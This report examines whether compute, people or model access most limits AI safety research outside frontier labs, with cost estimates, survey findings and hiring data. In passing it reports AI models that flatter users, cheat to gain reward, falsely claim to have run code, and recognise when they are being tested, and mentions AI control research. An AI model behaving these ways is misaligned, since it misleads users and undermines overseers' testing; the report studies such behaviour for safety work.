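Researchers who are short of compute tend to cut repeat runs, especially on larger models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately gave flaws, such as flattering the user or cheating to get a reward. They used five random seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, citing compute constraints. A single seed can't show how much of a result is due to chance. The shortage therefore weakened the evidence at the size closest to the frontier, though it didn't stop the experiment.

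### Long agent evaluations

An agent's costs build up because the model must process the whole record of its work at every step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and in each one Claude Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back from a tool.

1. Over the whole task the model writes 100,000 tokens, which cost $4.
2. It reads nothing at the first step, 2,000 tokens at the second and 198,000 at the last. The total is 9.9 million tokens, or $79 at the full price.
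3. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for tokens that its servers have kept from an earlier step, a practice called caching. With caching, the reading costs about $4, including a 25% surcharge for storing new tokens.
4. The task therefore costs about $8 with caching and $83 without it.

Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of agents, has 89 tasks and gives each agent five attempts at each task. If all 445 attempts were like the invented task, the evaluation would cost about $3,500 with caching and $37,000 without. Published costs for real runs can be wrong by a similar factor. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a run with a published cost of $489 that came to $42 once the researchers accounted properly for caching.

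Published costs for agent evaluations are mostly in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Newer models and longer tasks can cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of software tasks costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three recent models. Most of these benchmarks measure skill, but tests of whether an agent misbehaves use compute in the same way.

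Small runs often can't distinguish one agent from another. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, the margin of error on its score is about 14 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* looked at 35 cases in which a more expensive agent scored higher than the next cheaper one. In 27 of them, the data could not show that the improvement was real.

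Testing agents for rare misbehaviour is expensive. The 3,000 trials that cost $144 as short questions would cost about $24,000 as agent tasks at $8 each. A nonprofit with $50,000 a year for compute could afford only two such tests, with almost nothing left for other work.

### Testers who ran out of time

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that outside evaluators were struggling to test frontier models before release, partly because of rising compute costs. Bigger tests use more compute, and some benchmarks that could measure the models' hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build. Axios gave no figures for the compute.

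The prices it did report were for information about software flaws. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said the company had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At the lower price, information about one flaw would cost as much as two of the 3,000-run agent tests.

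Limited time and access were separate obstacles. Some testers had only days with a model, down from weeks in the past. Many shared a single connection with other testers, and the lab capped how much they could use it. If a lab allowed ten runs at a time and each took two hours, the 445-run evaluation would take nearly four days and the 3,000-run test 25 days, however much money the testers had.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios that testers face short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because the arrangement is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies. Chan also said models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that testing just before public release is too late, because a capable misaligned model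 could already do harm during training or internal testing.

The Axios report is based on a few interviews, some with people who sell evaluations, so it can't show how common each problem is. But at the prices above, a well-funded tester with only a few days would usually run out of time before money. More compute would help these testers mainly before the lab opens access, when they are building their tests and trying them on older models.

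### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Labs now rely heavily on this method, and safety researchers want to know whether it teaches models to cheat or to hide their reasoning. Generating the attempts uses most of the compute.

Small reinforcement learning experiments are affordable. *In-Training Defenses* included some on school maths problems, using one GPU at a time. A larger hypothetical run might have 1,000 rounds of training, with 1,024 attempts per round and 10,000 tokens per attempt, or about 10 billion tokens. Ornn estimates that running open-weight models on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. Generating the attempts would then cost about $1,200 to $3,600, not counting the cost of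 updating the model and running the software it practises on.

A lab-scale run would cost far more. One percent of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025 was about 9,000 H100-equivalents, and renting that many H100s for a month would cost $19 million. An outside team that runs the small version instead trains on fewer kinds of task and for less time. If cheating emerges only after long training on many kinds of task, the team may never see it.

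Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For example, a safety researcher might need to repeat it to find out whether removing documents about biological weapons keeps dangerous knowledge out of the finished model. Fine-tuning a finished model would not test this, because the model has already learned from the documents.

The compute needed is roughly six calculations per parameter for every token of training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that is

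6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ calculations

An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes roughly 410,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.2 million. Developers now often train on ten times as much text, which would bring the cost to $12 million. A model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the original amount of text, needs a hundredth of the compute and would cost $12,000. Khandelwal and colleagues' smaller example, Pythia-1B, would cost about $2,300.

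### Do findings on small models carry over?

How much outsiders lose by working on small models depends on whether their findings also hold for frontier models. Anthropic has cited the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason it exists, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Critics reply that most of the important safety questions can be studied with theory or with models well behind the frontier.

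Kane and colleagues' results partly support the critics. Their method worked on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with planted flaws, and then on models of 27 and 35 billion with flaws that nobody had planted. One of the larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered this false claim, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Updating 5% of the trainable parameters recovered 64% of the full effect for the false claims and none for the other two behaviours, which matches the search results.

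Models of 8 to 35 billion parameters are still far smaller than frontier models, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with alternatives in a realistic audit. The best share of parameters to update also varied. It was usually 3% to 10% on the smallest models, while separating the 27-billion-parameter model from its controls required updating 15% to 25%. The second range is a share of a small set of added weights, so the two are not directly comparable. *Consistency Training* also needed a different recipe at 70 billion parameters, with lower learning rates and, for most flaws, more passes through the data.

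Models of similar size can differ too. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, while two other open-weight models with about 32 billion parameters do not. So when a finding fails to carry over from one model to another, size may have little to do with it.

The case for using frontier models is stronger when researchers study behaviour that depends on ability. If a model can't tell when it is being tested, researchers can't use it to study what models do when they can tell, which is one of the problems Chan described. A weak model is also too easy a test for safeguards meant to contain a model that is trying to get around them.

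Small models are therefore better for showing that a flaw is possible than that a defence is adequate. Once a flaw is found in a small model, other researchers can look for it in larger ones, but a defence that works on a small model may fail on one capable enough to evade it. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the defence weakens as models improve, but the largest model takes most of the compute, and *Consistency Training* used only one seed at that size because its compute was limited.

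### What the publication record shows

A 2026 analysis examined the same dispute using 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. If safety research depends on frontier models, important results should cluster at the labs and appear soon after new models are released. GPT-5.6 Sol read each work and scored how far its central result depended on frontier models, which it could do for 477 of them.

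| Dependence on frontier models | All scored works | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No models needed, or non-frontier models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but the result also held below the frontier | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Influential work was somewhat concentrated at the labs. Papers with at least one author at a frontier lab made up 36% of those with known affiliations but 52% of the most cited. Only 6% of the lab papers needed a frontier model. The share was highest, at about 9%, in research on controlling and monitoring models, and zero in theory. The share of work that needed frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. The analysis tested timing only by year and did not measure how soon results followed a particular model.

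The scores are rough. The author checked only ten by hand and agreed with five, though the other five differed by one level and none involved the top category. Rewording the instructions to favour scores showing dependence on frontier models raised the top category to just 5% of a sample of 100, so the finding that few published results needed a frontier model seems fairly reliable. Citations are a poor measure of importance, and the labs' higher share of citations may reflect fame or staff quality as much as better models.

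The analysis has two larger weaknesses as evidence about compute. First, it measures dependence on capable models, which is only loosely related to the need for compute. Someone can query a frontier model for $480, while pretraining a small, weak model may cost thousands. Second, it counts only published work, so it leaves out unpublished research at the labs and every experiment that outsiders never ran. One academic safety researcher reports regularly thinking of experiments but not pursuing them for lack of compute. The low share of frontier-dependent work is therefore good evidence that outsiders can do plenty of useful research without frontier models, but weak evidence that they would do little more with extra compute.

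### Stopped, slowed and unaffected

The effect of a shortage depends on the researcher's hardware and budget. The table compares an academic, who can use four A100s for days or weeks but has no money for compute, with a nonprofit researcher, who has $50,000 a year to spend on it.

| Kind of work | Example cost | Academic with four A100s | Researcher with $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | About $0 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
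| Interpretability, up to about 32 billion parameters | $4 for one set of measurements | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
| Interpretability, a trillion parameters | $1,100 a day | Stopped | Slowed |
| Short questions to hosted models | $480 for 10,000 answers | Stopped without a small grant | Unaffected |
| Fine-tuning, 8 to 35 billion parameters | $1,900 | Slowed | Unaffected |
| Standard agent evaluation, frontier model | $3,500 | Stopped without a grant | Slowed |
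| Search for rare misbehaviour by frontier agents | $24,000 | Stopped | Slowed severely |
| Reinforcement learning, small models | A few thousand dollars | Slowed | Slightly slowed |
| Pretraining, 7 billion parameters | $12,000 | Slowed severely | Slowed |
| Pretraining, 70 billion parameters | $1.2 million or more | Stopped | Stopped |
| Reinforcement learning, lab scale | $19 million a month | Stopped | Stopped |

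A grant of a few thousand dollars would remove several of the academic's obstacles. The nonprofit researcher can do nearly everything except train large models, but has to choose between projects and will often settle for fewer repetitions. A major funder such as Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, could pay for one pretraining run at 70 billion parameters with about 0.1% of that money. A year of reinforcement learning at lab scale would take more than a fifth of it.

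## What do researchers say limits their work?

AI researchers more often say their work is limited by people and data than by compute. The best evidence is a 2022 survey of US researchers, in which the heaviest users of compute were an exception. The survey covered AI research in general, and no published survey seems to have asked safety researchers to choose between compute and other inputs. Researchers who study the most capable models also describe a separate obstacle, getting the labs' permission to run the experiments they want.

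### The 2022 survey of AI researchers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey in mid-2022. It published the results in a 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, and in the 2024 conference paper by Gelles and colleagues.

The survey team collected email addresses for 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most people on that list were academics, so the team used LinkedIn to find and add 3,894 people from industry. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

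The two publications give different sample sizes for the same survey. CSET's report refers to more than 400 researchers, which matches the 410 who finished the questionnaire. Gelles and colleagues refer to more than 500 because they also count 123 people who answered only part of it. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online archive of the survey materials, mentions another 47 responses that came through the team's own networks. Both publications exclude these responses, and including them does not change the main results.

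Gelles and colleagues don't state a response rate, but if all 31,066 addresses received an invitation, 533 responses is about 1.7%. With so few replies, the results could be far off if people with strong views about compute were more likely to answer. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because researchers frustrated by a lack of chips and those annoyed by the attention chips get both had a reason to reply.

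The team asked respondents about the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Of the respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a lack of skilled people limits research. Respondents rated each factor separately, and almost any good project depends on skill. A factor can be essential to a project even if more of it would add little.

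The question about doubling a project's budget comes closer to identifying a binding constraint, because respondents have to choose what to spend the money on first. 52% would hire, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The hiring figure combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, which may have raised it slightly, but the gap is still large.

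Respondents also said that over the previous two years they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They had revised projects about equally often for lack of compute and lack of researchers, and 76% had at least sometimes revised projects for lack of compute. In their papers, too, safety researchers more often report doing fewer repeat runs or using smaller models for lack of compute than cancelling an experiment.

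The survey's forecasts deserve less weight. While 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, only 40% expected it to do so over the next one, and more expected progress to come from better algorithms. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in a summary of the 2023 report, quotes CSET's warning that this may reflect what researchers find interesting. Researchers tend to prefer progress that needs their ingenuity over progress that comes from more chips. The labs have invested heavily in chips since then.

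### Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers

Gelles and colleagues found few differences between academics and industry researchers in how much compute they used or how much they worried about it. Academics reported spending less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years, but using about as many GPU-hours.

Part of the explanation is that 82% of academics used computers at their own institution, compared with 52% of industry researchers. The university had often already paid for the hardware, so the project itself could cost nothing. Two researchers could also report the same number of GPU-hours when one had done several times as much computing. At the training speeds used earlier in this report, an A100 does as much in an hour as an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU that many academics use, does in four or five. The 120 industry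 respondents worked at companies of all sizes, so their answers are weak evidence about the frontier labs.

Academics more often reported that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would hold back their work over the next decade. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, 35% of academics called better computing resources a significant factor in deciding whether to move to industry, while 70% named better pay. If compute were what most limited academics' work, one would expect more of them to move to industry to get it.

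### The heaviest users of compute

The heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, and academics in that group were the most worried. Heavy users had also changed their plans more often for lack of compute. In CSET's report, they were more likely to make compute their first priority for extra money.

These groups were small, and Gelles and colleagues say they can't draw strong conclusions about them. But the pattern matters for safety research because the field includes both very light and very heavy users of compute. Unlike theorists, researchers who train models by reinforcement learning or run thousands of long agent tests may closely resemble the heavy users in these groups. An average over the whole field could hide a severe compute shortage among these researchers.

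CSET worried that a public programme offering compute to everyone would mostly help people who already use a lot of it, and so widen inequalities. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to give researchers equal opportunities, but weaker if a funder wants as much good safety research as possible, since the heavy users may be the people who can do the most with extra compute.

Micah Musser, lead author on CSET's report, applied its findings to safety in The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023), arguing that safety research isn't necessarily very compute-intensive. Musser also cited an estimate that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research. At that share, CSET's 533 respondents would include about 11 safety researchers, too few to confirm or refute Musser's view, although the prices of typical safety experiments give it some support.

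### Language researchers reported more shortages

Safety researchers now mostly study language models, so they may have more in common with natural language processing (NLP) researchers than with CSET's sample, which also included people working on robotics and computer vision. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the NLP community that received 312 responses over 17 days in July 2021. Students were the largest group, at 38.5%.

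Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people with more than 100 GPUs each had about 86% of all the GPUs reported. Access does not seem to have improved much since then. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites the 2024 survey, in which the typical academic had about four GPUs.

In the past year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that was important to one of their projects because they lacked compute, while 36.2% had not had this problem. People at small companies had the least trouble, even though they were among those with the fewest GPUs. The amount of compute was therefore not the only thing that mattered, and the small companies may have chosen projects that suited their hardware.

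Lee and colleagues also asked how often people felt that more compute would have made their work "valued more by the community", with acceptance at a conference as the example. About a third (34.3%) answered often or always, another 34.3% sometimes, and 31.4% rarely or never. Work could be valued more without being more informative, since a reviewer may demand tests on larger models that make a paper more impressive but don't change what anyone learns from it. One of CSET's respondents similarly complained that reviewers often reject papers for having limited experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more.

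In a more recent study, *Chasing Compute*, Hao, Huang and colleagues examined thousands of papers from 2022 to 2024 on large, general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. They found that researchers with more compute were more likely to have papers accepted, but concluded that adding GPUs does not in itself lead to greater impact. These are correlations, and groups with many GPUs probably have other advantages, such as experienced staff. Even so, the findings suggest that some of the demand for compute comes from competition to publish.

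Lee and colleagues' survey and CSET's may differ less in how common compute shortages were than in the conclusions drawn. In CSET's survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, so 57% had done so at least occasionally. Almost the same share of the language researchers surveyed by Lee and colleagues had been unable to run an important experiment, though the two questions differ and cover different periods. Lee and colleagues asked only about compute, while CSET also asked about people and data, which proved a bigger problem.

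### People who have already adapted

CSET's results are much less reassuring if researchers adapt to the compute they have. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita said that academics without much compute had already settled into fields and projects that need less. More compute could still help the next generation of researchers, or let researchers solve problems that nobody can solve now.

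Surveys can miss many of the researchers whom a compute shortage pushed into other work. Suppose 100 students enter a field and 60 of them want to study large models, but there are only enough chips for 20. The other 40 turn to theory or small models. Ten years later, a survey asks all 100 whether a lack of compute has recently stopped one of their projects. The 20 who work on large models say yes and the other 80 say no. The survey finds a problem affecting 20% of the field, even though the shortage also changed the careers of another 40%.

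Nobody has measured how often this happens. It fits the finding that heavy users worry most about compute, but so does the simpler explanation that people worry about whatever their work requires. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to ask people what they would have studied if chips had been free, or give some of them chips and see whether they change topics.

Adaptation can hide a shortage of people as well as a shortage of compute. A researcher who has never had the money to hire will plan projects for one person, and may not think of the missing engineers as a constraint. The possibility of adaptation is therefore a good reason to distrust low reported concern about compute, but it doesn't show that compute matters more than people.

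The harm from a compute shortage also depends on what researchers work on instead. The CSET respondent who chose projects that don't need much compute added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" like that. If those projects are almost as valuable as the ones they replaced, the shortage does little harm. It does more harm when a question can't be studied at small scale, as with cheating that emerges only after long reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

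Both surveys came before ChatGPT, which adds to the uncertainty. The field has since changed in ways that could make researchers either more or less likely to say that compute limits their work. The largest experiments have become far more expensive, but researchers can now download powerful models or query them for a few dollars, so a lot of work that once needed a cluster no longer does.

### Has anyone asked safety researchers?

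The forum post mentioned earlier included a 2022 questionnaire to gauge demand for a shared cluster. It asked alignment researchers how much faster their work would go with extra compute. No results seem to have been published. They would have been hard to interpret, since people who want free compute are the most likely to respond, and the questionnaire was not meant to compare compute with other kinds of help.

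One commenter on the post described a Google programme that gives researchers free time on its AI chips. The commenter said many people couldn't use chip time worth more than $50,000 a month because they couldn't afford the other cloud services it required, which cost less than $500 a month. If that is right, they were offered plenty of chips but lacked the small amount of cash needed to use them.

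Also in 2022, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, asked people to describe the "pain points" of working in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the field's funding. The list has more than 40 complaints, some of them repeated, including a lack of supervision, too little feedback from top researchers and funding that is plentiful but hard to get. None of the complaints listed is about compute, which is notable because people could complain about anything. However, the sample wasn't representative, and much safety work in early 2022 was theoretical.

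A survey in Australia and New Zealand had a similar result. Its organiser first interviewed 35 people and drew up a list of 15 barriers, none of which was compute. The organiser then asked 37 people, 17 of whom already worked in AI safety, to rate each barrier from 0 to 5. Those interested in technical work gave the highest rating, 3.3, to a lack of mentorship. Financial limitations got 1.9. More than half of the full sample were still trying to enter the field, and someone who can't find a mentor or a job may never do enough research to run short of GPUs. The survey therefore supports the claim that newcomers are limited mainly by a shortage of people, but it provides little evidence about established researchers.

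*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) is more recent and covers researchers in AI safety and ethics, but it is about studies with human participants. Lack of time ranked as the biggest resource barrier, ahead of funding and access to participants. One interviewee contrasted the cost of paying participants with the cost of computational work, which they put at less than $1,000 per paper. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the costs given earlier for smaller experiments.

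In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated research topics on importance and on how much progress $10 million could achieve over two years. They rated eight topics as highly important but not tractable on that budget. Some concerned the security of AI systems, and others the inner workings of models, including how to extract knowledge stored in them. The ratings suggest that some safety problems need much larger projects, but they don't show whether the extra money should go to chips or staff.

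None of this adequately tests the claim that a shortage of compute is what most limits safety research outside the frontier labs. A better survey would be feasible, since Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop collected data from about 125 alignment researchers within a couple of months for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024).

### Model access as a third constraint

Some researchers have money and chips but lack the access they need to the model they want to study. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers about this for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Seven of them, all academics, said a lack of suitable access could decide whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had passed over entire projects and "just settled on other projects to avoid the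 limitations". A lack of model access can therefore push researchers into other topics, as a shortage of chips can.

Bucknall and Trager divide access into five types:

- **Sampling** means sending prompts to a model and collecting its answers, sometimes along with the probabilities it gave to different words.
- **Fine-tuning** includes both training on examples and reinforcement learning.
- **Inspecting** means looking at its parameters and at the internal activity that a prompt produces.
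- **Modifying** means changing those internals, for example by switching off one part to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- **Background materials** include the training data, copies of the model from different stages of training, and related models of different sizes.

Researchers' needs depend on their field. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers and found that almost all involved sampling, while nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers also involved fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers most often needed to inspect and modify a model's internals. Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 used only models built in-house. Only one of 18 academic papers did, and ten relied on open models. The sample overrepresents in-house access because Bucknall and Trager started with papers by five AI organisations and added papers that cited those papers.

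Missing information can also invalidate the conclusions of an experiment that ran without problems. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who published explanations for a model's odd behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it using human feedback. The explanations no longer applied once the author learned that this assumption was wrong, and more compute would not have prevented the mistake.

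Bucknall and Trager's interviews show that limited access stops some projects, but because the questions were about access, they don't show whether it stops more projects than compute or staffing does. Interviewees also mentioned cost. A PhD student said that querying hosted models could become expensive when an experiment needed enough answers for statistical significance. Another researcher, who needed to fine-tune a large model, had ruled out the biggest open ones because of the cost and complexity.

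Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since 2023, when several interviewees found the available ones too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to study. Researchers can now download models with around a trillion parameters. For questions these models can answer, the main obstacle has shifted from access to compute, because researchers no longer need anyone's permission but do need about $1,100 a day for hardware.

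### What more compute can't buy

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, gives five reasons, in order of expected severity, why lab employees might have better models than outsiders: labs may never release their best models, may release them late, may add safeguards that block legitimate research, may set high prices or usage limits, and may keep techniques such as fine-tuning to themselves. A larger budget would overcome high prices but would do little about the other problems unless the lab agreed to change its terms.

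When the post appeared in late June, the public could not buy access to the most powerful models at any price. Anthropic has since started selling its Fable models to the public, but with safeguards that make them refuse some requests. The poster had not heard of refusals blocking outside safety research and didn't expect them to become a major problem. Several commenters disagreed. One said that safeguards on cybersecurity had been a "huge issue" for their research on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be working against their users. Someone from METR said that if Fable's safeguards always applied to METR, they would badly affect its measurements of how well models can do AI research. According to another comment, Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict filters on that kind of work.

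Others had less trouble. One person had used Fable for about 2 million tokens of interpretability work on small models without a refusal, and OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions so that METR could test it before release. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and labs can change their filters at any time. But they show that a well-funded team can be unable to run a safety experiment on a model it is paying to use.

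The table shows how far more compute, or money to buy it, could help with each kind of limit.

| What the researcher lacks | What more compute or money can do | What still depends on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Enough answers from a public model | Pay for more queries | Raising a usage limit |
| Fine-tuning or access to internals | Do the work on an open-weight model | Any such work on a closed model |
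| Training data and intermediate versions | Train a smaller model from scratch | The records of the closed model's training |
| A model that doesn't refuse the task | Use an open-weight model with fewer safeguards | Removing a closed model's safeguards |
| An unreleased model | Prepare and rehearse tests on older models | Access before release |

In most rows, money buys a substitute, but how useful the substitute is depends on the research question. Researchers can use an open-weight model to find out whether a certain flaw can exist, but not whether a particular frontier model has it, which is what an outside evaluator usually has to determine.

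The forum post is mainly about another use of models, which is to speed up outsiders' own research. Its author suggests that giving outside groups the same models as lab staff might be better than increasing those groups' headcount tenfold, because a delay in access matters more as progress accelerates. In one scenario for early 2029, the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up only ninefold. The author admits that these figures probably overstate what outsiders would lose, since much of their work is in areas where AI helps less. The figures are also forecasts, so they support negotiating access early but don't show that access is the main constraint now.

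A commenter on the post pointed out that studying a model requires different access from using it as an assistant. An assistant mostly needs to be capable and willing to help, but a model is more useful to study if researchers can fine-tune it and see its internals. A lab could therefore let outsiders code with its best model and still prevent them from checking that model for hidden flaws.

When a lab gives permission, compute matters again. The $24,000 search for rare misbehaviour described earlier would cost just as much if the lab removed the safeguards and raised the usage limit.

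## Why have funders and hiring managers said that people and projects are scarcer?

Funders and hiring managers mostly report a shortage of experienced people: researchers who can supervise others, managers and grantmakers. They have fairly good evidence of this shortage, including jobs they advertised and couldn't fill. They have much weaker evidence that compute matters less, because nearly everyone who collected their views asked them about hiring.

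The claim that people and projects are scarcer than compute could mean that there are too few able researchers, too few mentors to supervise them, too few good projects, or too few grantmakers to find and fund those projects. The difference matters because fixing one shortage can worsen another. A new training programme, for example, adds able researchers who then need mentors.

### Able researchers

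The claim that too few able people want to do safety research has the least support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026. That is a lot of newcomers for a field that already has a few thousand researchers, according to Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety talent programmes.

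But Zurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that the organisers think too few of their applicants are good. The organisers may be wrong. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend very little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Zurek thinks the field may be losing many promising people this way.

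Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months and warns that the review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially Coefficient Giving and MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones. Much of the evidence below comes from those two organisations, so it does not independently confirm the review's findings.

### Mentors

The best evidence for a shortage of mentors is a set of 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman of MATS spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government. Most of the interviews were about technical research. Teichman reports impressions and gives hardly any counts, so it is unclear how many interviewees held each view.

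Interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. An organisation can therefore have the money for a new hire but nobody to supervise them. Such organisations hire only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. They can also tolerate few hiring mistakes, so they trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications. Newcomers can get such a recommendation through a fellowship, but some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

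Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but their own rules on headcount stopped them.

AI tools have made organisations less keen to hire juniors. Interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents, because they notice and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept what the agent produces, and someone later has to rewrite it. Organisations still mostly want researchers who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but they expect to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. They expect to put more weight on "research taste", which means choosing promising questions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance.

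BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar answers from more than ten hiring managers, who struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. BlueDot, which runs free introductory courses on AI safety, adds that these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match large technology companies' salaries. Part of the shortage is therefore due to a lack of money, since some of the people these organisations want already work somewhere that pays more.

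### How thousands of applicants and a shortage can coexist

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the numbers for its summer 2026 fellowship, which had about 100 mentors.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
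| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS made its largest cut before any mentor had seen the applications. It used a language model to score them and dropped 1,187 people who had passed the first screening, to get the pool down to a size mentors could review. Mentors' time therefore limited how many applications they could read as well as how many fellows they could supervise.

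The figures don't show whether MATS could fill many more places if it had more mentors. Existing mentors ranked only 63 people beyond those who got offers. They may have seen few other good candidates, but a mentor with room for one fellow also has little reason to rank many candidates.

A field can have many good applicants and still be short of staff. Suppose it has 50 senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors. Two thousand people apply for the 150 junior places, and 400 of them would do good work under supervision. The field accepts 7.5% of applicants and turns away 250 good ones. Its organisations are still right to say that they can't find the people they need, because they need senior researchers. Another good applicant would not increase the field's output, but another senior researcher would, by doing their own work and supervising three more juniors.

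A mentor shortage like this doesn't rule out a shortage of compute, since all 200 people at work in the example might be waiting for GPUs. It can even strengthen the case for funding compute. If no more senior researchers are available this year at any salary, compute may be the most useful thing a funder can buy, even if everyone agrees that mentors are scarcer. This depends on how effectively money can ease the mentor shortage, for instance by raising salaries enough to attract people from the labs or by paying for juniors to learn to supervise.

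### Managers and generalists

Some people in the field think researchers of any kind are easier to find than people who organise their work. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based partly on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, calls research management a substantial bottleneck. People who care about AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage it. The field also lacks executives, and someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could be very useful even with little experience of AI.

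If that is right, organisations could relieve some of the mentor shortage fairly quickly by hiring project managers and executive coaches from other fields, since a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. These managers can take over some of the supervision that senior researchers do, though probably not deciding which experiments are worth running.

A 2025 survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations also found the worst shortages outside research. According to *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Many of these organisations work on policy, so the list is only a rough guide to what technical research groups need.

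Kairos and Constellation make the strongest claim, which is that generalists (such as programme managers, operations staff and founders) are "currently the binding constraint". In their experience, and that of organisations they know, an advertisement for a research job attracts dozens of qualified applicants, but one for other work may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements. About 20 fellowships train researchers, while roughly seven train people for other roles and will produce only about 300 fellows in 2026.

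However, they were comparing generalists with researchers, not with compute, and they were advertising a new residency for 15 to 30 generalists. Some of the scarcity also comes from the requirements, which include strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. An organisation that dropped those requirements would have more candidates, though perhaps worse ones. Zurek found plenty of anecdotes about a shortage of founders and leaders, but no solid data.

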